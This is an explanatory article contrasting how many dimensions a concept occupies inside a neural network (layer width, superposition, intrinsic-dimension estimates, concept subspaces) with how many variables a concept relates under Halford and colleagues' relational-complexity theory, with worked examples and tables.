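# Representational dimensionality and relational complexity: two measures of how hard a neural network's concepts are to grasp

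## Two meanings of "dimension"

Representational dimensionality and relational complexity are two measures of how complicated a concept is. Representational dimensionality is the number of separate quantities a neural network uses to hold the concept. Relational complexity is the number of variables a person or machine must consider together to apply it. Machine-learning researchers mostly work with representational dimensionality. Relational complexity comes from psychology, where it helps explain why some short problems are hard to think through. Both fields call the things they count "dimensions", but the two counts can differ by a factor of a thousand.

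### What a network stores

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. An automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers in those steps over many examples until the outputs are good. In a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer takes in these lists, mixes information between them and passes on new ones. The list that one layer computes for one input, or for one token of it, is called an activation. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and picture it as a point in a space, much as two numbers pick out a point on a map.

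The width of a layer, also called its ambient dimension, is the number of coordinates in its activations. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a width of 768. The essay *LLMs and Beyond* gives a width of 4,096 for Meta's Llama models, which is right for the common mid-sized ones, but the largest, with 405 billion parameters, has a width of 16,384. Engineers fix the width before training, and it is the same for every input. A model with a width of 4,096 uses that many numbers to represent the word "the" and just as many to represent a line from a proof, so we can't learn anything about a particular concept from the width alone.

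Roughly, a network stores a concept in its activations if someone who has only the activation can work out the concept's value. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, treat a concept as a set of possible outcomes, such as the 28 professions that label a collection of short biographies. They run each biography through BERT, an older language model from Google, keep a single activation for the whole text, and train a simple classifier to predict the profession from that activation alone. If the classifier does better than always guessing the most common profession, the activation contains information about profession that the classifier can use.

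The simplest form of storage is a direction, a line through the space of activations. Earlier studies reviewed by Naowarat and colleagues suggest that language models store many two-way distinctions this way, such as past versus present tense. In a toy network with a width of three, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) might stand for past tense. We read the concept off an activation by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The activation (2, 1, −1) gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, a strong reading, while (−1, 1, 3) gives 0.2, a weak one. Adding the direction to either activation raises its reading by 1, so the same direction can be used to change the concept as well as read it.

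Past tense uses two of this toy network's three coordinates, and other concepts can use the same two. Real networks share coordinates much more extensively. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A layer's width is therefore not a count of its concepts either.

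Some concepts need more than one direction. According to IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, GPT-2 and the French model Mistral 7B both represent the days of the week as points around a flat circle, which takes two directions. The circle is two-dimensional in both models, although the small version of GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and Mistral 7B has 4,096. A separate measure, intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways in which a set of activations varies, and it is often far below the number of coordinates.

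### A concept as a relation

Psychologists who study reasoning instead count how many things a concept relates to one another. The standard account, *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998), introduces this measure with the example of choosing a restaurant.

Suppose first that the choice depends only on how much money a person has. That is a relation between two variables, money and restaurant. A relation, in this sense, is a set of allowed combinations of values, here a set of pairs that match each amount of money with a place to eat. Now let the importance of the occasion matter as well. A more important occasion calls for a more expensive restaurant, but importance may have more influence on someone with plenty of money than on someone with little. The pairs become triples, which might look like this (the entries are invented):

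| Money | Occasion | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| little | ordinary | noodle bar |
| little | important | noodle bar |
| plenty | ordinary | bistro |
| plenty | important | hotel dining room |

Importance makes no difference to the choice in the top two rows and a large difference in the bottom two. Its effect depends on how much money there is, so the three variables have to be considered together. Halford and colleagues then add hunger, which might make people extravagant, though not if they are really poor. This turns the triples into quadruples, and with two levels of hunger the table would grow to eight rows and four columns.

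The number of columns is the arity of the relation, or the number of variables it links. Relations of arity two, three and four are called binary, ternary and quaternary. The number of rows does not affect the arity, so the relation would still be ternary if the table listed a hundred levels of money.

When counting the variables in a relation, it is easy to forget the outcome. Three influences on a choice, plus the choice itself, make a quaternary relation. Halford and colleagues compare this to experiments, where a design with two factors and one measured result corresponds to a ternary relation. But a relation does not need to have causes and an effect. "Bigger than" is a binary relation between two things. Addition is ternary because it consists of every triple, like (3, 2, 5), in which the first two numbers sum to the third. Proportion, a/b = c/d, is quaternary, and any three of its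 numbers can be used to find the fourth.

An n-ary relation is a subset of the possible combinations of n values, one from each of n sets. The 1998 paper's central proposal is that mental effort rises with the number of variables a person must process at the same time, up to a soft limit of about four. Counting a relation's columns gives only a first estimate of that number, because some relations can be split into smaller ones without losing information.

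### Where the word causes trouble

Halford and colleagues call each variable in a relation a "dimension". The term is reasonable, because each place in a relation can take different values and so is a source of variation. They want to measure the number of such sources. The term also fits the geometry, since their manuscript describes an n-ary relation as a set of points in an n-dimensional space. For example, the three-column restaurant table is four points in a space whose axes are money, importance and restaurant.

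The two uses are hard to tell apart because an activation is also a point in a space, but the axes are different. Each axis of the restaurant space is a variable of the problem that a diner could name and think about. Each axis of activation space is one number in a layer's output, which may not mean anything by itself. A single variable of the problem may span hundreds of these axes or share one with a thousand other features.

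In section 4.2.10, on network models of relations, the 1998 paper warns that a relation's dimensionality "should not be confused with the number of elements in a vector". The distinction matters for the paper's own model, which gives each variable of a relation a separate vector, so money would have one list of numbers, importance another and restaurant a third. The relation would be ternary whether those lists were ten numbers long or a thousand.

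The warning has had little effect on how people write. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Harvard and the Broad Institute, equates relational complexity with arity and describes the related variables as the dimensions that a representation has to span. Later it uses "dimension" to mean an axis of a grid, in number puzzles where a missing value can depend on all the cells around it. A cell has up to 8 neighbours in a flat grid, 26 in a cube and 80 in a four-dimensional grid, so a puzzle on a three-dimensional grid can have a relational complexity of 26.

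Separate letters help distinguish the two counts. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) uses d for the width of a model's activations and r for the number of arguments in a relation, and tests Llama models of three sizes on artificial prompts with r from 3 to 6. The width grows fourfold from the smallest model to the largest, from 4,096 to 16,384, while r depends only on the prompt.

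Some designs also specify a third quantity, the number of items stored. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) proposes a working memory with 10,000 coordinates that can hold up to ten vectors at once. The gap between 10,000 and ten gives some idea of how much such counts can differ within one machine, although storing ten items is not the same as relating ten variables.

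The days of the week show how these counts differ in a real model. A child can learn the rule that Tuesday plus three days is Friday. The rule relates three variables: the starting day, the number of days added and the resulting day. Mistral 7B represents the days on a circle that spans two directions, in a layer with 4,096 coordinates. All three counts are correct, and any of them could be called the number of dimensions.

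### Why the choice of number matters

A growing number of researchers hope to learn from AI models by looking inside them as well as reading what they write. This hope rests partly on game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts that AlphaZero arrived at concepts and strategies that human experts did not know. Language models may also have unfamiliar concepts, which *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* calls "alien". That paper describes a way to make a model explain such concepts in English. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person has learned one by showing them new cases, such as chess positions, and measuring how often they correctly predict the value that the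 machine assigns to the concept.

This hope conflicts with the claim that the most interesting of these concepts will be beyond any human mind. That may be true of some of them, but the claim is that a concept has more of something than a person can handle, so it needs a number. Width is the most readily available one. It appears in a model's published specifications, it is large, and no one can picture a space with thousands of axes. In *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a friend of the blogger guesses that GPT-4 does "something incomprehensible in 1000-dimensional space". The remark is casual, but it implies that the size of the space is part of why its contents are incomprehensible.

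Duede and Davey (2024) reason similarly in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They attribute the opacity of trained networks in large part to their "extremely high dimensionality and nonlinearity", along with the partly random way training sets the weights. They do not specify which dimensions they mean, which could be the width, the number of weights or the size of the input. They worry that mathematicians cannot tell what procedure a trained network follows, which is a fair concern at almost any width. But a person might still be able to understand the procedure, or any one concept in it, once somebody had worked it out.

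The model's 4,096 dimensions and the human limit of about four measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is a thousand times out of range. By the same comparison, people's own concepts would be out of range too. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports an analysis by Hebart and colleagues of 4.7 million trials in which people judged how similar objects are. Accounting for the judgements took 66 dimensions, and more data would barely raise that number. Although 66 is far more than four, nobody infers that people cannot grasp their own concept of an apple.

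A concept with low arity can also be hard to find. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) discusses a small network that learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Clock addition relates three numbers, which is well within anyone's capacity. But the researchers could decode the network only because they knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves, and recognised it in the network's workings. Someone without that training would have been stuck, and neither the width nor the arity would have explained why.

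Judging whether a model's concept is too complex for people therefore requires knowing how many dimensions the concept takes up in the model, how many variables it relates, and which of those two numbers the human limit applies to.

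## Counting the dimensions a concept takes up in a model

Researchers use "dimensionality" for at least four properties of a network: the width of a layer, the number of features the layer holds, the intrinsic dimension of a set of activations, and the size of the subspace that carries one concept. These can differ even in a tiny network. Suppose a layer has three coordinates and all its activations lie on a tilted circle. The width is 3. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the angle, fixes a point's place on the circle. Reading or changing a position on the circle takes a subspace of 2 dimensions, because the circle lies in a plane. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle of this kind. These three numbers don't determine how many features the layer holds, which depends on how many separate facts someone can recover from its activations.

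Width is used to estimate how much memory and computation a layer needs, and it is the maximum dimension of any subspace. The number of features matters for how many different things a layer can represent across all possible inputs. Intrinsic dimension describes how many independent ways activations vary over a particular set of inputs. Only the concept subspace is specific to a single concept, so its dimension is the relevant number for assessing a claim that a concept is too big for people to grasp.

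*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) lists four statistics for a set of activations (intrinsic manifold dimension, covariance rank, effective rank and factor count) and notes that they can differ. Covariance rank is the number of perpendicular directions along which the points vary at all. The tilted circle, for example, has a covariance rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

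### More features than coordinates

A layer of width n has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so it could hold at most n features if each needed a direction at right angles to all the others. Superposition removes this limit. The number of features may then be far larger than n, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on the features inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

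*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, arranged like the spokes of a regular pentagon, each 72 degrees from the next. Each spoke has length 1, and each feature is read off the activation as before. When only feature 1 is active, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two far spokes read −0.81, so a cut-off at 0.5 picks out the right feature. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation is the sum of their directions. They read 1.31 each and the other three read below zero, so the cut-off still picks out the right features. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. The cut-off then misses both active features and picks out feature 2 instead.

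Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at any moment. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with toy networks in 2022. In their set-up, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also uses, M input features pass through a bottleneck of N neurons, with M larger than N, and the network is trained to rebuild the input. The rarer the features were, the more of them the trained networks packed into the same neurons, at nearly right angles. Elhage and colleagues measured this packing in "dimensions per feature", which is N divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the pentagon this is 2/5, or 0.4 of a dimension for each feature.

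*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) ranks four quantities, each far larger than the one before: the number of features active at one moment, the number of neurons, the total number of features, and the number of possible patterns of active features. With 10,000 features and at most three active at once, about 167 billion patterns are possible.

Researchers can't directly count the features in a real model, though. To find features, they often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list called its dictionary. They choose the length of that list before training, so a reported count of millions of features partly reflects that choice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates this dictionary width from three other counts: the features a layer can represent, the features someone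 can read out together, and the features the network can compute with. Even to determine whether a layer holds more features than coordinates, researchers must first specify a list of candidate features, a tolerance for errors and a type of decoder.

All of these counts concern a layer's capacity. A large total does not show how complicated any one feature is, because a network might hold a million features with one direction each.

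### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

Estimates of intrinsic dimension start from a collection of activations, such as those a model computes at one layer for 10,000 prompts. The usual estimators rely on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are scattered evenly along a line, each has about twice as many neighbours within two centimetres as within one. On a sheet it has four times as many, and in a solid eight times. In d dimensions the factor is 2^d, which is about a million when d is 20. In 20 dimensions, almost all the neighbours within a given radius therefore lie near the edge of that region, so the nearest neighbour is hardly any closer than the tenth.

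The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, turns this into a number:

1. Pick an activation x and measure the distances to its k nearest neighbours, from T₁ (the nearest) to Tₖ (the farthest).
2. Divide Tₖ by each of the smaller distances and take the natural logarithm of each ratio.
3. Average the logarithms and divide 1 by the average.
4. Repeat this for every activation and combine the results.

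As a formula, the estimate at x is

d(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) give the derivation in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. If the points around x are evenly scattered in d dimensions, the probability that a neighbour inside the radius Tₖ lies within a fraction u of that radius is uᵈ. The formula gives the value of d that makes the observed fractions most probable.

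Suppose k is 4 and the four distances are 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. Dividing the largest distance by each of the others gives 2.00, 1.43 and 1.18. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.693, 0.357 and 0.163, which sum to 1.212, so the estimate is 3 divided by 1.212, or about 2.5. Around another activation, the distances might be 1.80, 1.90, 1.95 and 2.00. The logarithms then sum to 0.182, and the estimate is 16.5. The estimate is higher because the first three neighbours are almost as far away as the fourth. Multiplying all the distances by ten would change neither estimate, because only the ratios matter.

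*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) lists two ways to combine the local estimates in the last step: the ordinary average and the harmonic mean. For local estimates of 2.5 and 16.5, the average is 9.5 and the harmonic mean is 4.3.

Two popular variants differ mainly in which neighbours they compare. TwoNN uses the nearest two. Gride uses more distant pairs, such as the second and fourth or the 32nd and 64th, which makes it less sensitive to short-range noise.

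### Estimates from language models

Joshi and colleagues applied these estimators to 28 open-weight models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, sentiment, and cause and effect, as well as simple arithmetic, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, from which the model produces its answer. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 37, while the models' widths ranged from 768 to 4,096. In the outputs of the feedforward blocks, the estimate typically rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. On many tasks, the peak came shortly before the layer at which the correct answer became readable. They treat this link only as a correlation and call the estimates noisy.

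In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) ran six smaller models from three families on Wikipedia passages, taking about 1,800 activations per layer. The table gives the highest estimate from any layer, excluding the raw token embeddings.

| Model | Width | TwoNN peak | Maximum-likelihood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
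| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The widest models are 2.7 times as wide as the narrowest, but the TwoNN peak stays between 19 and about 22. Mabrok takes this as evidence that the activations lie on a smooth surface with only 1 to 3 per cent as many dimensions as the model's width. The agreement between the models is impressive, but all six were processing the same kind of text, and the choice of text can affect the estimate a good deal.

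Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show this by comparing nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, which has a width of 4,096. Nouns had a higher measured dimensionality at nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimensionality. The first result therefore doesn't show that nouns take up more dimensions because their meanings are more varied.

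The reversal depends on which activations are neighbours. Osman and colleagues based each estimate on 128 neighbours at a time. With 400 examples of every word, all 128 can be the same word in other sentences, so the estimate reflects how one word varies with context. With about four examples per word, nearly all of them must be other words, so the estimate reflects the variety of the vocabulary. The switch begins when the number of neighbours equals the number of examples per word. They derived this rule without fitting anything to the data, and it held for all six neighbourhood sizes they tried. Comparisons of intrinsic dimension therefore need matched samples, because otherwise the estimates may measure different quantities.

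### Why a rising estimate is a problem

Schulte and Rügamer have a more basic objection. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension of a network's activations can't increase from one layer to the next, yet nearly all published estimates rise in the early layers.

The proof uses the fact that most network layers are Lipschitz, which means that a layer can multiply the distance between two activations by at most some constant L. Matrix multiplication, the common activation functions, residual additions and normalisation all have such a limit, and so does any sequence of them. A layer therefore sends everything within a small distance r of an activation to within L × r of the new activation. This means that a ball of radius L × r around the new activation holds at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius r around the old one. Dimension measures how fast this share shrinks as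 the radius goes to zero, where multiplying the radius by a constant makes no difference. The share can't shrink faster after the layer than before it, so a layer can lower the dimension but can't raise it, much as someone can crush a sheet of paper into a line but can't turn it into a solid block by any limited amount of stretching.

However, standard self-attention, the step in language models that mixes information between tokens, has no overall limit on stretching. It does have a limit when its inputs stay within a bounded range, and the result then holds within that range.

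Schulte and Rügamer also reproduced the contradiction. With 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, the Gride estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B all rose in the early layers. The TwoNN estimates for image networks also rose in the early layers, even when the researchers analyzed one category of image at a time.

Researchers often present intrinsic dimension estimates as lower bounds, because nearest-neighbour methods are known to underestimate high dimensions. On artificial data with a known dimension, Schulte and Rügamer found that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The shape of the estimated curve must also be wrong, because it rises at some layers, while the true dimension can only fall or stay level from one layer to the next. Researchers therefore can't rely on these estimates to compare layers.

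Strictly, a language model's activations have dimension zero, so an estimate of 20 is too high. The vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many prompts and therefore only countably many activations, and any countable set of points has dimension zero.

This last result suggests to me that the strict definition isn't quite what people want from the number.

The theorem is about distances that shrink to zero, but an estimate from 10,000 prompts compares neighbours that are some way apart. At those distances, the apparent dimension can rise without contradicting the theorem. For example, a long, narrow ribbon looks like a line from far away, and stretching it sideways makes it look like a sheet, although it had two dimensions all along.

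Something similar seems to happen in the models. Schulte and Rügamer found that in early layers the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios towards 1 and the estimates up. The estimates closely follow an entropy measure that rises as the variance of the activations spreads more evenly over different directions. Width can't explain the higher estimates, because it stays at 4,096 throughout, and neither can the angles between activations, which hardly change on average.

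The estimates are therefore still useful as a rough measure of this spread, preferably alongside the entropy itself. But a peak of 20 doesn't show that a model "thinks in 20 dimensions" or that a concept can need at most 20 directions.

### Finding the subspace of one concept

To find a concept's subspace, researchers usually start with inputs for which they know the concept's value. They record the model's activations and average them separately for each value. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to rank directions by how much the averages differ along them, and keep the first few. With K values, the averages can differ along at most K − 1 independent directions, so two values give only one. The choice of labels therefore limits how many dimensions this method can find, regardless of the model.

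Naowarat and colleagues then test the subspace with four measures, all of which depend on training simple classifiers. Retention is how accurately a classifier can identify the concept from the subspace alone, and leakage is how accurately it can do so from everything outside the subspace. Purity is the classifier's error on a second concept inside the subspace, and interference is its error on that second concept after the researchers remove the subspace. Ideally, retention and purity are high, and leakage and interference are low.

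Naowarat and colleagues estimated subspaces in BERT for binary gender and for the 28 professions. One method used the weights of an ordinary linear classifier, and the other was LEACE, a concept-erasure method. Both gave subspaces with excellent retention, but the classifier's subspace leaked badly, with much of the information still available outside it. BERT's activations evidently hold some of this information more than once. A subspace that works well for reading a concept may therefore be one of several, and its shape and size may depend on the method.

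Some concepts, such as speaker identity, also have no fixed list of values. In HuBERT, a speech model, the best methods found compact subspaces for 39 speech sounds that also worked for new speakers, but speaker identity was much harder to capture. A 40-dimensional subspace estimated from 40 speakers did poorly at distinguishing 40 others. Estimating it from 1,172 speakers helped a little. Results kept improving as the researchers enlarged the subspace to as many as 700 dimensions, but by then it also contained information about speech sounds.

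### One direction or several

Concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can see or touch, can be nearly captured by a single direction in a model's activations. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, collected Wikipedia sentences containing nouns that people had rated for concreteness from 1 to 5. They asked four models to rate each noun in its sentence and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for low-rated nouns from the average for high-rated ones, then combined these differences into one direction per model.

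They tested the direction on 500 pairs of sentences that use the same noun, once literally and once figuratively, such as a broken window and a window of opportunity. From the middle layers onward, a randomly chosen literal use gave a higher reading than a randomly chosen figurative one about 90 per cent of the time.

Comparing two groups always produces a direction, so finding one proves little. Measuring how much the rest of the activation adds is more informative. On four collections of idioms and metaphors, the reading along a single direction in Llama-3.1-8B scored between 93 and 96 on the same kind of test, where 50 is guessing. A classifier trained on all 4,096 coordinates scored between 95 and 99. The gap was wider on one collection of metonymy, in which a word stands for something related to it (as in "the church joined the movement"). There the direction scored 86 and the classifier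 96.

The direction also affects what the models write. When Ghosh and Jiang asked for a plain rewrite of 100 figurative sentences, the models produced between 39 and 52 literal versions. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations raised the number to between 67 and 75. Subtracting it to make literal sentences figurative had a smaller effect, raising the number of figurative rewrites from none to between 9 and 15 per 100. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the direction may also represent other properties that tend to accompany concreteness.

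A single number can represent a scale like concreteness, but it would force animals or countries into an order. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods of locating six concepts with many values (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models. For animals, they recorded activations from sentences that stop just before an animal's name, used them to estimate a subspace, and drew random points from it. They then blended each point into a model's activations while it answered an unrelated request. If the subspace represents the concept well, the answers should mention many kinds of animal and still be fluent and relevant. Another language model judged the answers.

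In Gemma-3-1B, the two single-direction methods averaged 1.04 and 0.68 out of 2 on a combined score. Five methods that fit a subspace around a central point averaged between 1.54 and 1.59. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't capture such concepts well.

Their other results make it hard to say how many directions are needed. They tried subspaces of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, and the scores changed little with size. Much of the advantage came from the central point, which the single-direction methods lacked. Scattering points evenly around that centre, without estimating any directions, scored 1.39 in Gemma-3-1B, although it did much worse in the other models. The simplest single-direction method and its subspace version also gave similarly varied answers (1.42 and 1.53), but differed greatly in whether those answers clearly mentioned the concept (0.63 and 1.64).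 The benchmark is therefore better evidence that location matters than that a concept like "animal" takes up any particular number of dimensions.

### The counts for GPT-2 XL

There are enough published measurements of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, to compare the different counts. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) searched this model and four larger ones for directions that separate 18 reasoning concepts, including modular arithmetic, set intersection and causal chains. They expressed each concept in six forms, such as English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation. They then averaged over the forms to get one point per concept, and kept the main directions along which the 18 points differ.

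The separation between concepts improved quickly up to five directions and barely after eight to ten. Eighteen points can differ along at most 17 directions, so a longer list of concepts might need a larger subspace. In GPT-2 XL, a classifier trained on the concepts in one form identified them in another form 53 per cent of the time using ten directions, compared with 33 per cent using the whole activation.

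Yuan and Su also swapped activations between two forms of the same concept. Replacing all 1,600 coordinates in GPT-2 XL preserved 47 per cent of its ten most likely next tokens, while replacing only the ten directions preserved 90 per cent. Replacing ten random directions preserved about 99 per cent, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that the ten directions matter. Deleting them changed the model's predictions, which is better evidence that they do.

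| What is being counted in GPT-2 XL | Count |
|---|---|
| Coordinates in one activation (width) | 1,600 |
| Features in superposition | No agreed number; possibly more than 1,600 |
| Intrinsic dimension at the peak layer, on Wikipedia text | 20.2 with TwoNN, 27.0 with maximum likelihood (Mabrok) |
| Directions that separate 18 reasoning concepts | About 5 to 10 (Yuan and Su) |

The last row is the most relevant to a claim about modular arithmetic in GPT-2 XL, but it covers 18 concepts together. Distinguishing modular arithmetic from the other 17 might take only one direction.

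## Counting the variables a concept relates

Modular arithmetic relates three numbers, however many directions GPT-2 XL uses for it, and anyone who knows clock arithmetic can see this without inspecting the model. The variables in other concepts are harder to count because some relations split into smaller ones. For instance, a table of people, birthdays and star signs has three columns, but the birthday alone determines the star sign. The table can therefore be split into one of people and birthdays and another of birthdays and star signs without losing information, and nobody using the two tables has to consider more than two variables together.

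Halford and colleagues define a relation's effective complexity as the lowest arity to which someone can reduce it without losing information. Their test borrows its operations from the theory of databases:

1. Write every allowed combination of values as a row of a table.
2. Split the table into smaller tables that have fewer columns but share one, and delete repeated rows.
3. Rejoin the smaller tables by matching rows on the shared column.
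4. Compare the result with the original.

Rejoining the parts of a split table always brings back the original rows. If it also produces rows that the original table did not contain, the split has lost information.

### Who played what, and where

The 1998 paper's own example has two people, two games and two places. Suppose that these three facts are all there is to know:

| Person | Game | Place |
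|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school |
| John | soccer | park |
| Mark | soccer | park |

This relation has three variables, but its effective complexity is binary because it can be split into two tables without losing information. One table lists who played which game (John–tennis, John–soccer, Mark–soccer), and the other lists where each game took place (tennis–school, soccer–park). Matching their rows on the game gives John–tennis–school, John–soccer–park and Mark–soccer–park, which are exactly the three original facts.

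Whether a split works depends on which column the smaller tables share. If they share the person instead of the game, John is matched with both games and both places, and rejoining the tables produces false rows in which he plays tennis at the park and soccer at the school. One split that rejoins without false rows is enough to lower the count, so an analyst has to try every split before calling a relation ternary.

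If we add a fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school, the table of people and games stays the same, but the table of games and places gains the pair soccer–school. Rejoining the two tables on the game now gives five rows.

| Person | Game | Place | One of the four facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school | yes |
| John | soccer | park | yes |
| John | soccer | school | **no** |
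| Mark | soccer | park | yes |
| Mark | soccer | school | yes |

The other two splits also fail. Sharing the person produces the same two false rows as before, and sharing the place produces false rows in which John plays soccer and Mark plays tennis at the school. Halford and colleagues conclude that the relation is now ternary. With three facts, the game alone determined the place. Adding the fourth makes the place depend on the player too, because soccer can happen at either place but John plays it only at the park.

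A more lenient test would use all three pair tables at once (person–game, game–place and person–place) and accept any row whose three pairs all appear in them. The false row still passes, because John played soccer, somebody played soccer at the school, and John played something at the school. Only a record of all three values together rules the row out.

One extra row changed the answer, so the test is reliable only when the list of rows is complete. An analyst who had missed the fourth fact would have called a ternary relation binary. A missing row can also make a binary relation look ternary. Suppose John did play soccer at the school and nobody wrote it down. The full table then has the same five rows that rejoining produced, so the relation is binary. Anyone who applies the test to a concept in a model therefore needs the complete set of allowed combinations, or a rule that generates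 them, rather than a sample of cases.

When a rule allows infinitely many rows, we can still reason about what the smaller tables would contain. Halford and colleagues do this for the relation x > yz, with positive fractions. Any two of the values can occur together, given a suitable third, so the pair tables exclude nothing and rejoining them allows every triple, true or false. Addition is ternary for the same reason. Any two numbers can appear together in some true sum, so the pair tables can't exclude 2 + 2 = 5. By contrast, "a is larger than b, which is larger than c" has three variables but can be split into a > b and b > c without losing information.

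Halford and colleagues raise and reject the argument that any relation can be made binary by naming each row of its table. For example, JTS could name the occasion when John played tennis at the school, and that row would become the pairs JTS–John, JTS–tennis and JTS–school. Matching the pairs by name recovers the original table without any false rows. They reject the argument because somebody has to create the names. To label an occasion JTS, a person must take John, tennis and school together, which is already a ternary step. A shorter code built from two values, such as JT for John and tennis, fails if John plays tennis at both places. They also find it implausible that people facing a new problem would have suitable names ready.

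This seems right for new problems. It's less clear for familiar ones, where people may have learned the names long ago.

### Transitive inference and proportion

Someone who hears that John is taller than Mary and that Mary is taller than Sue can conclude that John is taller than Sue. This is transitive inference. Each statement compares only two people, so the inference might look binary, but Halford and colleagues treat it as a relation among three statements. For four people a, b, c and d, listed from tallest to shortest, the table is:

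| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| a > b | b > c | a > c |
| a > b | b > d | a > d |
| a > c | c > d | a > d |
| b > c | c > d | b > d |

Splitting this table at the second premise and rejoining the parts produces two false rows. One gives b > d as the conclusion from a > c and c > d. Although b is taller than d, that doesn't follow from premises that don't mention b. The other two ways of splitting the table also fail, so the 1998 paper counts transitive inference as ternary.

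But this result is weaker than the one for the four facts about games. Joining all three pair tables restores the four original rows exactly, because no original row pairs the premise a > c with the conclusion b > d. Transitive inference is therefore binary on the lenient test. Halford and colleagues allow three pair tables when they split "a is larger than b, which is larger than c", so it's hard to see why they should allow only two here.

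A better argument for the ternary count comes from how people make the inference. Halford, Andrews and colleagues (2012), in *Computational models of relational processes in cognitive development*, describe a person who arranges Bob, Tom and Peter in a mental line. "Tom is taller than Peter" means Tom could be at the top or in the middle, and the person needs "Bob is taller than Tom" to know which. Neither premise fixes Tom's position alone, so the person has to fit three people into one order. This argument applies only to people who use a mental line-up.

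Proportion, a/b = c/d, is quaternary even on the lenient test. Any three positive numbers form a true proportion with a suitable fourth, so the three-column tables contain every combination of three positive numbers, and rejoining them allows false proportions such as 4/8 = 3/5.

An analogy can have the same form as a proportion but be simpler. "8 is to 4 as 27 is to 2" is not a proportion, but it is a valid analogy if the relation is "larger than". Halford and colleagues point out that the solver needs only one binary relation, which applies to both pairs. A child asked to complete "mother is to baby as horse is to what?" can identify the relation from the human pair and then use it to find "foal".

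### Chunking and segmentation

People use plenty of concepts that involve more than four variables. Halford and colleagues explain this with two ways of reducing the load.

Chunking means treating several related items as one unit. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation between three variables, but a driver who reads 60 km/h off a dial is dealing with only one. That reading stands for 60 kilometres in one hour, 120 in two, and every other combination with the same ratio. Acceleration is the difference between two speeds divided by the time between them. That relates four variables if each speed is a chunk, or six if each speed is split into distance and time. If acceleration is also treated as a chunk, then force, which is mass times acceleration, involves only three variables. Chunking in this way lets a student learn a lot of physics without relating more than four variables at once.

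The drawback is that people can't access the relations inside a chunk while they are using it. The driver can't work out from the dial alone how the speed would change if the same trip took half the time, and has to go back to treating distance and time as separate variables. Chunking also takes experience, because people learn a chunk by repeatedly encountering the same items together.

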